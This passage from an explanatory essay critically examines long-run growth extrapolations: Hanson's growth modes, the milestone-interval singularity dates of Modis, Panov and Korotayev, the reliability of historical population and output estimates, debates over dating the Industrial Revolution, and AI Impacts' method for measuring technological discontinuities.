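The date depends on what he assumes stays the same from one mode to the next. If each mode multiplies output by a similar factor before another replaces it, the next transition falls in 1976 or 1996 based on hunting and farming, and in 2072 based on brain growth. He also tries counting doublings of the industrial mode from 2020, at 6.3 years each. That mode would end in about 2067 if it lasted for as many doublings as farming (7.6), in 2075 if it matched hunting (8.9) and in 2120 if it matched brain growth (16).

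Hanson describes a case in which the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% (from 4% to 4.24%, for example). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BCE to 2040. He admits it is hard to see in detail how this could happen, but points out that forecasts of farming or industry would have seemed equally fantastic beforehand.

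The plain sum of exponentials has as many adjustable numbers as the CES version and fits the same data almost as well, with a squared error only about 9% larger. But it needs an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, between farming and industry. This adds two much smaller speedups to the sample, so the next doubling time could be from about three weeks to four years. The possible dates are 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162.

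Hanson's forecasts changed as he revised his model. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected a new growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, to a doubling time of perhaps two weeks. The final version, Hanson (2000), gives a doubling time measured in days, but its wording is more cautious. In the passage that *A note on historical economic growth* quotes, the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode, and the economy "could see" the change.

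One of the three similar-looking CES speedups compares brains with economies. Excluding it leaves two, of 7.9 and 7.2 halvings of the doubling time. If these are random draws from a normal distribution, the standard formula for predicting a third draw gives a 90% interval of 3.7 to 11.4 halvings, or a doubling time of about a day to six months. The same calculation for the date, using 8.9 and 7.6 doublings, gives 2027 to 2117. Even these intervals depend on the assumption that another mode will come and resemble the earlier ones.

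Hanson tested the method by refitting his models to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and actual growth was 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold growth because it placed the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020, but it gave nearly the same final doubling time, 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of speed.

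The CES version also fails to match growth since 2000. When two modes contribute equally, its growth rate is the average of theirs. Industry's rate is 11% a year and farming's is 0.1%, so the economy should have been growing at about 5.5% in 2020, but actual growth before the pandemic was about 3%. De Long's series accounts for part of the gap, since its 37-fold rise in a century is 3.7% a year, more than most estimates. The 6.3-year doubling time, from which Hanson calculates both the speed and the date of the next mode, therefore looks too short.

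It is also uncertain whether the past really consists of steps. Hanson's CES version had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for his best single hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But the CES version has eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola has two or three. A comment in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, apparently by Roodman, points out that any curve will fit if the modeller adds an error term without specifying how the errors behave. Hanson has since changed his mind about one step. His fit made the change from foraging to farming sharp, but in *Testing My Growth Model* he argues that it was about as smooth as the industrial transition and began around 100,000 years ago.

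The sample does show that large accelerations are possible. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson concludes only that growth has sped up greatly before, and that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another such acceleration.

### Milestones at shrinking intervals

Hanson uses few transitions because he counts only those that changed the growth of the whole economy. Other forecasters have compiled longer lists of milestones in evolution and history, such as the first flowering plants or the invention of printing. The intervals between these milestones get shorter towards the present, and extrapolating this trend gives a date.

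Suppose each interval is 1/α as long as the one before, with α greater than 1. After an interval of d years, all the later intervals together last

d/α + d/α² + d/α³ + … = d/(α − 1)

If α is 2, an interval of 100 years is followed by intervals of 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into the next 100 years. At each milestone, the time left before the singularity date D is the same multiple of the latest interval, so the frequency of milestones rises in proportion to 1/(D − t). This is the hyperbola of the doomsday equation, with milestones per year in place of population.

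The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who also forecast 20,000 years of progress for the twenty-first century, made such charts famous in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the first event happened. He expected the singularity in 2045. One of his charts used milestones from the forecaster Theodore Modis, who had drawn the opposite conclusion from them.

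In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) combined thirteen sets of turning points into one list. The version Kurzweil used has 27 entries, from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet. Modis assumed that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He also assumed that all his milestones are equally important, so the complexity each adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next. He fitted an exponential curve and an S-shaped logistic curve, preferred the logistic, and concluded that complexity was already growing as fast as it ever would.

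At about the same time, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov listed 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life four billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He estimated α at 2.67 and the singularity date at 2004.

Panov's estimate uses the whole list, but the formula d/(α − 1) can also be applied to one interval at a time. The table uses α = 2.67 throughout and takes the midpoint where Panov gives a range of dates.

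| Interval on Panov's list | Length in years | Implied singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Axial Age to Middle Ages (650 BCE–515 CE) | 1,164 | 1212 |
| Middle Ages to early modern period (515–1500) | 985 | 2090 |
| Early modern period to steam and electricity (1500–1835) | 335 | 2036 |
| Steam and electricity to information revolution (1835–1950) | 115 | 2019 |
| Information revolution to 1991 | 41 | 2016 |

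The factor by which the intervals shrink varies widely. The third from last is about a third as long as the one before it, which is the expected ratio, but the Middle Ages lasted almost as long as the period before them.

Andrey Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, a study he first published in 2018, re-analysed both lists. He points out that Kurzweil called the trend exponential, although it is hyperbolic. He then fitted the formula

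y = C/(D − t)^β

where y is 1 divided by the number of years to the next milestone. For the Modis list he obtained a D of 2029, a C of 2.05 and a β of 1.003. For Panov's list D was 2027, C was 1.89 and β was 1.01. The measure R², the share of the variation in the data that a fitted curve accounts for, was 0.999 in both cases. With C close to 2 and β close to 1, the next milestone arrives when about half the remaining time has passed. Two hundred years before the singularity date, milestones come once a century, and two thousand years before it, once a millennium.

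### Why the points fall on a line

An R² of 0.999 is unremarkable here because the two axes are not separate measurements. The interval after a milestone is part of the time left before the singularity date, so it can't be longer than the time left, and it will be a sizeable fraction of it unless the next milestone follows almost at once. On the Modis list, the interval is between 34% and 75% of the time left. Both axes of Korotayev's graph are logarithmic and cover about eight powers of ten, so variation within that range is barely visible.

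Random dates would fit a straight line nearly as well as the real lists do. If 27 dates were drawn at random between ten billion years ago and the recent past, with an equal chance of falling in each power of ten, a line through their logarithms would have an R² of about 0.97 on average. The real lists fit better because their milestones are more evenly spaced, which the compilers may have caused unintentionally. Modis, for example, merges neighbouring events into clusters, which removes short intervals. His fifth milestone contains the Cambrian explosion, the first trees and the first reptiles, all dated to 430 million years ago, whereas Panov dates the Cambrian explosion separately, to between 590 and 510 million years ago.

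A high R² is also very weak evidence for the date. On the Modis list, moving D from 2029 to 2100 lowers R² only from 0.999 to 0.998, because the date depends on the last few points, as it does with the population hyperbola.

The graph does rule out milestones spread evenly over four billion years, because a list of 20 would then have them about 200 million years apart, with probably none in the time of our species. The listed events may crowd towards the present because progress really sped up, but people also know far more about recent events and have not yet had time to forget the minor ones. Panov gives the events of 1991 the same rank as the Cambrian explosion. Modis included the Internet when it was, by his dating, five years old. A scholar making such a list in 1500 would presumably have included several inventions and wars of the fifteenth century, and would have calculated a singularity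 date not long after 1500.

The historian Henry Adams made a similar calculation in 1909. Korotayev reports that one version put the singularity in 1921 and another in 2025.

The rule that makes all milestones equally important hides this problem. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis 2026) lists 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. Under the rule, the complexity a milestone adds is inversely proportional to the time before the next one. That gap is 400,000 years for fire and 28 years for the Internet, so the Internet added about 14,000 times as much complexity as fire did. Nobody has measured complexity independently to check this. Modis acknowledges that the choice of milestones is subjective and says that Nobel laureates and other reputable sources have corroborated his. But his earlier list dates *Homo sapiens* to 555,000 years ago and fire to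 325,000, while the new one dates fire to 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* to 300,000, reversing their order.

### Whether the lists are independent

Korotayev shared many of these doubts. He had complained about how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated their milestones, and says he began to take them seriously only when he found that both lists fitted nearly the same equation. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work, and they had no sources in common. Modis used eleven, all in English, and Panov used thirty, including eighteen Russian works and nine translations into Russian. The lists give essentially the same name and date only for the origin of life. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven, and few of them match.

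This is good evidence that neither man copied the other, but weaker evidence of a law. Different events, in different numbers, may produce the same line because the method is the same, since almost any list that covers every power of ten will give a β near 1. The lists could also agree because their sources, though different, follow the same conventions. Panov's early revolutions are mostly boundaries of the standard geological eras, and both lists follow the textbook sequence of farming, cities, classical thought, printing and steam.

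The agreement on the date depends on the most recent entries, where the lists are most alike. Both men were writing just after 2000, and both lists have a milestone in 1950 and another in the 1990s. Panov's own method gave 2004 for the list from which Korotayev obtained 2027. Changing the method therefore moved the date by 23 years, compared with two years for changing the list.

Korotayev also links the milestones to population. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin showing that world population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's human milestones and the next, while the intervals shrank by about the same factor. The frequency of milestones was therefore roughly proportional to the number of people, with a correlation of 0.997. Kremer's loop from people to ideas would explain this. However, any two hyperbolas with the same exponent and singularity date are proportional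 to each other, so the correlation adds little to the finding that both curves fit. Korotayev himself attributes the closeness of the population and milestone singularity dates largely to coincidence. The loop also cannot explain the milestones from the billions of years before there were people.

### Milestones since 2000

Korotayev's formula for the Modis list, taken literally, puts the next milestones after the Internet in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. The method has no rule for deciding whether an event qualifies as a milestone, though an enthusiast could find a candidate for each date in the recent history of computing. In an update to his 2002 article, Modis judged that none of the milestones an exponential trend implied for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared.

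Korotayev does not expect the acceleration to continue either. He takes the singularity date as a sign that the pattern of growth is about to change, as it did for population decades before the date in the doomsday equation. He believes the slowdown has already begun. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* also accepts the hyperbolic trend without expecting it to continue. Panov went on to study the slowdown of science and technology.

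The date that Modis's logistic curve gives for the next milestone has changed. In his update, he expected it around 2033 and thought it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts AI as a past milestone and puts the next one at about 2050 to 2052. The 2026 list dates AI to 2023, ten years before the predicted cluster.

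Modis's evidence for a peak is also thin. The last four intervals on the 2026 list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. Under his rule, the complexity added has never fallen from one milestone to the next, and the latest value is the highest. The fitted curve peaks between the thirteenth and fourteenth milestones, after the last value used in the fit, so the decline he forecasts comes entirely from the shape of the curve he chose.

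## What historical data can and cannot say about when growth changed

Roodman's hyperbola and Hanson's growth modes depend on much the same record of world output. Governments began regularly measuring national output only in the twentieth century, so for earlier dates researchers multiply an estimate of population by an assumed income per person. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year, the income Angus Maddison took as bare subsistence, to get $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars.

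### How the long-run series are built

Most of the early population figures come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which both Kremer and Roodman use. Historians base estimates of early populations on a few ancient censuses, such as those of Rome and China, and on how many people a given kind of farming could feed. McEvedy and Jones admitted that their early figures were hypothetical and said they had "not often" pulled numbers out of the sky. They also sometimes inferred a country's population from their view of its economy, so using their figures to study how economies grew can be circular.

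Roodman notes that published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%. But the researchers who compiled them copied and adjusted one another's numbers, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the totals were independent.

The income figures involve more guesswork. Maddison put average world income at $467 in 1 CE, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. Historians think European wages rose after the Black Death because it killed so many workers, but in Roodman's series, world income per person drops from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

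De Long estimated past incomes from population growth. He observed that from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he applied this relationship back to one million BCE. Roodman's reconstruction of the method gives average incomes of $404 for 1 CE, $494 for 1000 and $512 for 1500. By these figures, the average person became over a fifth richer in the first millennium, whereas Maddison estimates that they became slightly poorer.

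De Long also added a quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman leaves this out, since goods must have improved before 1800 too. The adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth after 1800. It is the main reason output rises 37-fold in the twentieth century in De Long's series and only about 19-fold in Maddison's. Hanson relied mostly on De Long, so part of the growth rate in his industrial mode comes from this assumption.

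The table shows what these choices do to a single date, 1 CE. The totals are products of the two columns before them.

| Estimate for 1 CE | Population | Income per person | GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison | 226 million | $467 | $105 billion |
| Roodman | 170 million | $467 | $79 billion |
| De Long, before the quality adjustment | 170 million | $404 | $69 billion |
| De Long, after it | 170 million | $101 | $17 billion |

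The highest total is six times the lowest. Other demographers give even higher population figures. Jean-Noël Biraben estimated about 250 million, and John Durand preferred a range of 270 to 330 million.

The figures from before farming are worse. Hanson's estimate of half a million people in 750,000 BCE matches a 1984 calculation by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. Roodman checked the calculation and found that Weiss's stated area of 34.5 million square kilometres and density of 0.28 people per square kilometre give 9.65 million people, about 19 times the total Weiss printed. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss quickly assumed that the 1984 paper contained an error.

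In Roodman's series, income per person rises by a factor of 1.4 between 10,000 BCE and 1500, while population rises by a factor of about 106, from 4 million to 425 million. Measured in logarithms, population accounts for about 93% of the growth in GWP. Testing whether growth rose with output over this period is therefore nearly the same as testing whether population growth rose with population.

The result of that test can depend on the population estimate for 1 CE. If 170 million people were alive then, population grew by an average of 0.037% a year over the preceding ten thousand years and 0.061% a year over the next fifteen centuries, which looks like acceleration. With Biraben's estimate of 250 million, the rates are 0.041% and 0.035%, and the acceleration disappears. An error of that size is quite possible. HYDE, a population database for climate modellers, gives a margin of 75% either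 way for its 1 CE figure. If that margin is applied to 170 million, the population's average doubling time between 1 and 1500 could have been anywhere from 450 to 2,900 years.

### One long acceleration or a few jumps

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared two accounts of past growth. In the first, the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century, and the Industrial Revolution was just the steep part of the curve. In the second, the growth rate stayed low, with no lasting upward trend, until some barrier fell in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution and a faster kind of growth began. He concluded that the data do not favour the first account over the second, mainly because the data are so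 poor. For example, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE trace back to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to population up to 1700. An exponent b of zero would mean steady exponential growth, and his confidence interval for b ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. The interval excludes Kremer's value of about 1, but its upper end is close to Roodman's 0.55, so it is hard to tell from the pre-1700 data whether growth was steady or accelerating substantially. When Garfinkel gave longer time periods more weight, b became clearly positive, but only because of the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without that observation, b was indistinguishable from zero until about the Industrial Revolution.

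Including the Industrial Revolution in the data makes b positive, but Garfinkel pointed out that this would happen whether growth had been rising all along or had jumped once. A made-up history with no growth before 1700 and 2% a year afterwards also gives a positive b. A fit to the whole of history can therefore confirm that growth rose and stayed higher, but not that it had been rising all along.

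In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel sometimes treated evidence against a b of 1 as evidence against any positive b, although any positive value leads to a singularity. Garfinkel agreed. Roodman also thought the made-up history was an unfair comparison, because a careful statistician checks a fitted curve's errors as well as its exponent. If growth had jumped once, a smooth curve would be too high or too low many times in a row.

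Roodman's own model fails in this way. Even when he refitted it for each date, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions. If the errors were independent, the probability of three such results in a row would be 1 in 1,000. Roodman accepted that growth may be better described as episodic, so on this point the more rigorous test supports Garfinkel.

Archaeology offers some evidence that does not depend on McEvedy and Jones. Researchers count the pieces of charcoal, bone and other remains dated to each period, correct for decay, and use the count as a rough guide to population. Many of the regional curves rise steeply for a short time, then stay flat for a long time or decline. The researchers often attribute the rise to the start of intensive farming. Over the few thousand years around such a rise, population grew at about the rate that standard estimates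 give for the years 1 to 1500. This pattern fits occasional bursts of growth better than gradual acceleration.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects growth to accelerate, distrusted these curves because when people change how they live, they also change what they leave behind. He also suspected that researchers might be dating the start of "intensive" farming by the rise in population it was supposed to explain. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are more or less useless for this purpose. He had also tried genetic estimates of past population, but another commenter objected that these measure the number of ancestors who contributed to today's genetic diversity. That number could fall while the total population grew if one tribe wiped out another and then multiplied.

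Garfinkel leans towards a jump mostly for reasons outside these datasets. He says most prominent economic historians think something about growth changed during the Industrial Revolution. It happened in Britain and its close neighbours, while China, with about thirty times as many people, made little technological progress in the same period. If new ideas depended mainly on population size, the Industrial Revolution would have been more likely to happen in China. Countries of similar size also grow at very different rates today. South Korea's economy may have grown ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, which suggests that institutions can hold growth down for decades and that growth can speed up once an obstacle is removed.

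The sources of growth changed as well. Much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 came from quick-ripening rice, American crops and converting marshes and hillsides into fields. Before coal, nearly all the energy for making or moving things came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. This made it hard to raise output per person past a certain level.

Christiano agreed that the population figures for 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but thought that discarding them only returned people to the views they would have held without them. He considered continuous acceleration the simpler starting point, because a theory of separate growth modes has more adjustable numbers and fits the gradual acceleration after 1500 poorly. He also argued that a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies makes a jump harder to explain, since something must have made them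 all change together. Garfinkel replied that the changes might have caused one another. He also doubted that growth after 1500 could show which view was right, because potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population a one-time boost.

World totals make it hard to tell a sudden change in growth from a gradual one. Christiano suggested that growth might appear to jump when a small, fast-growing group becomes a large part of the world. The same arithmetic can make a sudden local change look gradual. Suppose a region with 1% of world output starts growing by 2% a year while the rest of the world grows by 0.1%. World growth is then 0.12%. After 200 years the region produces about 30% of world output and world growth is nearly 0.7%, although no place has changed its growth rate since the start.

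The disagreement matters for forecasts because a history of jumps, unlike a smooth curve, does not give a date for a singularity. AI Impacts notes in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* that someone who believes in separate growth modes might expect slower growth in the present mode than a hyperbola predicts, but also expect a new and much faster mode at some point. Garfinkel thinks that if growth has jumped twice, the natural estimate of the chance of at least one more jump is above 50%. Roodman points out that Hanson's successive modes could add up to a singularity if each arrived sooner than the last. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration in *A note on historical economic growth*. Garfinkel's critique therefore removes most of the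 support for a date such as 2047, but a large acceleration remains quite possible.

### Dating the Industrial Revolution

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the best documented of the great transitions, so it should be the easiest to date. In 1960 the economist W. W. Rostow described a "take-off" from slow to self-sustaining growth between 1783 and 1802. The first modern output estimates, by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, seemed to broadly support him. They put British output growth at about 2% a year from 1780 to 1800 and 3% from 1800 to 1830.

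In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised these rates down to about 1.3% and 2%. Cotton and iron had grown very fast, but they made up a smaller part of the economy than the older estimates implied. The economic historian Anton Howes made the same point in reply to Garfinkel, arguing that even a huge advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because nearly everyone worked in farming.

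The revision also moved the start of growth earlier. Britain's output in the mid-nineteenth century is fairly well known, so if growth before then was slower than earlier estimates had suggested, output per person in 1750 must have been higher. Some of the growth must therefore have happened before 1750. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later estimated British output per person back to 1270 and found slow but steady growth from the beginning of their data.

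Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, looked instead for the start of productivity growth in England. They worked from wages and population, which are among the best-measured quantities over such a long period. Their simplest equation is

W = (1 − α)·A·(Z/L)^α

W is the real wage, A is productivity (TFP), Z is the fixed amount of land and L is the number of workers. The exponent α measures how much wages fall when more people work the same land. If α were 0.5, halving the population would raise wages by 41% with no change in productivity. Researchers who know α can calculate A from wages and population.

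The Black Death provides one way to estimate α, because it reduced the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. Between 1300 and 1450 repeated plagues halved England's population, and wages rose substantially. As the population recovered, wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity could not have grown much in between. After that, wages were higher than the old relationship between wages and population would predict.

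Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero from 1250 until about 1600, then 2% a decade until 1800, and 5% a decade, still only about 0.5% a year, between 1810 and 1860.

The estimated size of the second acceleration depends heavily on how the model treats land. Steam power replaced energy that had come from woodland and pasture, so extra workers pushed wages down less than before. Bouscasse and colleagues let the importance of land decline after 1760, at a pace they infer from rents, which rose only modestly while the numbers of workers and machines grew very fast. If they hold it constant, they get a much larger break in productivity in 1810. A good part of the apparent burst of invention may therefore reflect the economy's declining dependence on land.

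Other series give different histories. Gregory Clark estimated productivity for the whole English economy from wages, rents and returns on capital, and found it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it rose by 96% between 1500 and 1850, and Robert Allen estimates a rise of 162% for farming alone. Clark himself wrote that the swings in his series would be inexplicable unless they were measurement error.

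| Series for England or Britain | When growth begins or speeds up |
|---|---|
| Total output, Deane and Cole | Sharp acceleration after about 1780 |
| Total output, Crafts and Harley | Milder acceleration, from a higher starting level |
| Output per person, Broadberry and colleagues | Slow growth from 1270 |
| Productivity, Bouscasse and colleagues | Begins in 1600, faster from 1810 |
| Productivity, Clark | No overall rise between the fifteenth century and the mid-nineteenth |
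| Real wages of unskilled building workers | Peak around 1450, sharp rise after 1800 |

Wages stagnated in the eighteenth century while productivity grew, because population was also growing quickly. Dating the change in growth by living standards therefore puts it two hundred years later than dating it by productivity. The date also depends on whose purchases are used to measure living standards. Howes cites a comparison by Clark in which a farm labourer buying the goods of his own time did not regain his medieval standard of living until the nineteenth century. Measured by what a middle-class American buys today, however, workers' purchasing power rose steadily from about 1500.

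Revisions to a single study can also move the dates. In the 2021 abstract of the Bouscasse paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), productivity grew by 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810, and growth then accelerated rapidly. In a later draft, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) estimated 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% from 1770. In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) lowered the early rate again, to 2% a decade from 1600 until about 1800. All three versions put the start of growth in 1600, but the date of the second acceleration moved from 1810 to about 1770 and then to about 1800.

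Another weakness of statistical tests for a break is that they can find one in a series that accelerates smoothly. Such a test fits one average growth rate to the whole series, then splits the series at each possible date and fits a separate average to each side. The date that leaves the smallest errors is the best candidate, and it counts as a break if the improvement over a single average is larger than chance would produce after allowing for all the dates tried. Suppose the growth rate climbs evenly from zero to 1% a year over two centuries. The best single break is at year 100, between averages of 0.25% and 0.75%, although the growth rate rose no faster in that year than in any other. If the same climb continues for another century, the best break moves to year 150.

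Bouscasse and colleagues find zero productivity growth before 1600, but they acknowledge that the very slow growth implied by Kremer's population data for 1200 to 1500 is also within their margin of error. The break in 1600 could therefore reflect either a sudden start or a slow acceleration that had until then been too small to detect.

The start date matters to forecasters who measure time from the last growth transition. In 2026, the modern era of growth is 426 years old if it began in 1600 and 216 years old if it began in 1810.

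### Steady growth in the leading economies

Records since the late nineteenth century are far better, but they pose a different problem for anyone who expects acceleration. The United States has the best long-run data among the richest economies. Its income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting upward trend in the rate. At that pace, income rose about twelvefold between 1870 and 2019. If the growth rate had risen with the level of income, even with b at only 0.5, it would have increased from 1.7% to about 6% a year over that period.

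In Maddison's figures, growth in world output rose from about 2% a year between 1870 and 1913 to nearly 5% between 1950 and 1973, then slowed to about 3%. But much of the increase came from poorer countries adopting methods that already existed elsewhere, and that source of growth shrinks as they catch up, so income in the leading economies is a better guide to how fast new technology arrives.

Recent steady growth is stronger evidence against acceleration when time is measured in doublings of output instead of years. Christiano argues that an acceleration should take a few doublings to arrive, however many years those take, so he gives the five centuries after 1500 about as much weight as the previous eleven thousand years. World output doubled about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500, and about six times between 1870 and 2019. By his own reasoning, then, recent decades without acceleration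 are much stronger evidence than a similar period of the same length in antiquity. He accepts that the recent slowdown fits continuous acceleration poorly and should raise the probability of stagnation, but he still thinks acceleration will probably resume eventually.

Those who expect growth to accelerate usually attribute the steady period to falling birth rates, and they expect AI to restore the lost feedback from output to research. The number of researchers still grew during that period because countries moved more of their people into research, but ideas also became harder to find, which roughly offset the increase. Roodman is less sure that population explains the steadiness, as his doubts about American population growth show.

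This explanation is plausible, but if falling birth rates broke the feedback between output and ideas, the fitted curve that produced the dates no longer describes the economy and can't predict when the feedback will return. That would depend on when AI can do the work of researchers, which can't be estimated from population figures for 1 CE.

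## Converting an advance in one technology into years of progress

For a single technology, the measure of progress is some aspect of performance, such as speed or strength, and the reference rate comes from its past records. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the rate.

### The basic conversion

If the measure has been rising by a fixed amount each year, then

years of progress = (new level − old level) / yearly advance

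If it has been growing by a fixed percentage, then

years of progress = ln(new level / old level) / g

where g is the continuous growth rate. (For a rate quoted per year, such as 3%, g is ln 1.03.)

AI Impacts is a research group that looks to history for evidence about the future of AI. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention now raises it to 800. The 200-unit advance equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the invention arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts calls this a 95-year discontinuity.

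The answer is smaller if the old trend was exponential. Suppose the measure was rising by 2 units a year when it stood at 600, a growth rate of 0.33%. The advance is then ln(800/600)/0.00333, or about 86 years, and the discontinuity is 81 years. The exponential trend would have reached 800 sooner than a linear one because its yearly increase keeps growing.

Researchers have to estimate the rate from earlier records, which can widen the gap between the linear and exponential estimates. If the measure had climbed from 200 to 600 over two centuries, the average advance was 2 units a year and the average growth rate was 0.55% a year. For a further rise to 800, the linear trend still gives 100 years, but the exponential one gives only 52.

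A slow trend can change the answer much more than this.

| Trend before the jump from 600 to 800 | Years of progress | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, starting at 2 units a year | 86 | 81 |
| Linear, 2 units a year | 100 | 95 |
| Linear, 0.2 units a year | 1,000 | 995 |
| Linear, 0.02 units a year | 10,000 | 9,995 |

The invention is the same in every row. As the old rate approaches zero, the years of progress grow without limit, so a modest improvement after a long standstill can amount to thousands of years. For a completely flat trend, the formula divides by zero. The margin of error also grows as the old rate shrinks. If that rate is 0.02 units a year, give or take 0.01, the advance could equal anywhere from about 6,700 to 20,000 years.

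### A search for sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) applied this method to 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. The researchers wanted to know how often progress jumps, because people disagree about whether AI will improve suddenly on its way to human-level ability.

They collected about ninety suggestions from friends, from questions on Facebook and Quora, and from people who responded to a reward offer. They also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They then looked for data on each suggestion and dropped many for lack of it.

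At each new record, a researcher judged what the trend had been up to that point. By default, the researchers used a straight line or an exponential, and they preferred the exponential in doubtful cases. They calculated the rate as the average between the first and last points of the chosen period, not from a line of best fit. A single jump did not change the expected rate, but after two in a row they started a new, faster trend. They also subtracted the years since the last record from the size of each jump, so a century without progress followed by a century's worth at once did not count as a discontinuity.

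A discontinuity counted as substantial if it represented at least ten years of progress, and large if it represented at least a hundred. Many trends were too irregular for a jump to mean much, so a researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear break from an established trend. Of the 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 were large, and 14 of those, caused by ten events, were also robust.

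| Event | Measure | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
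| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

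The number of years of progress that nuclear weapons represented depends heavily on the assumed trend. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had improved from about half to about twice the strength of TNT per unit of weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. With these rounded numbers, an exponential trend gives about 5,600 years, close to AI Impacts' estimate, while a linear trend gives 3 million.

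The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the Royal Navy's ships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The Eiffel Tower's lead also depends on which trend is used. It was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, which had hardly risen since the pyramids, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure standing at the time.

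A measure can jump even when the technology has improved gradually. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years by 1919, when one first had the range to cross the Atlantic. It was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, so years of improvement appeared in the transatlantic speed record all at once. The telegraph's jump of 2,085 years applies only to short messages. The first cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in the amount of information that telecommunications could carry over a given distance.

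Discontinuities were most common in measures only loosely related to what people wanted from a product. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. Six others tracked something closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and averaged 0.3. Nobody has shown that this pattern would hold in a larger sample, but it is a reason to distrust big numbers from a narrow measure. For example, shipbuilders took about forty years to surpass the size of the *Great Eastern*, but the ship ran at a loss.

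Some famous inventions caused no discontinuity in the measures AI Impacts checked. Penicillin did not bring ten years' worth of progress at once in reducing American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that did much to start the current period of AI research, was not ten years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though that trend was based on only two years of data. Chess programs also improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018.

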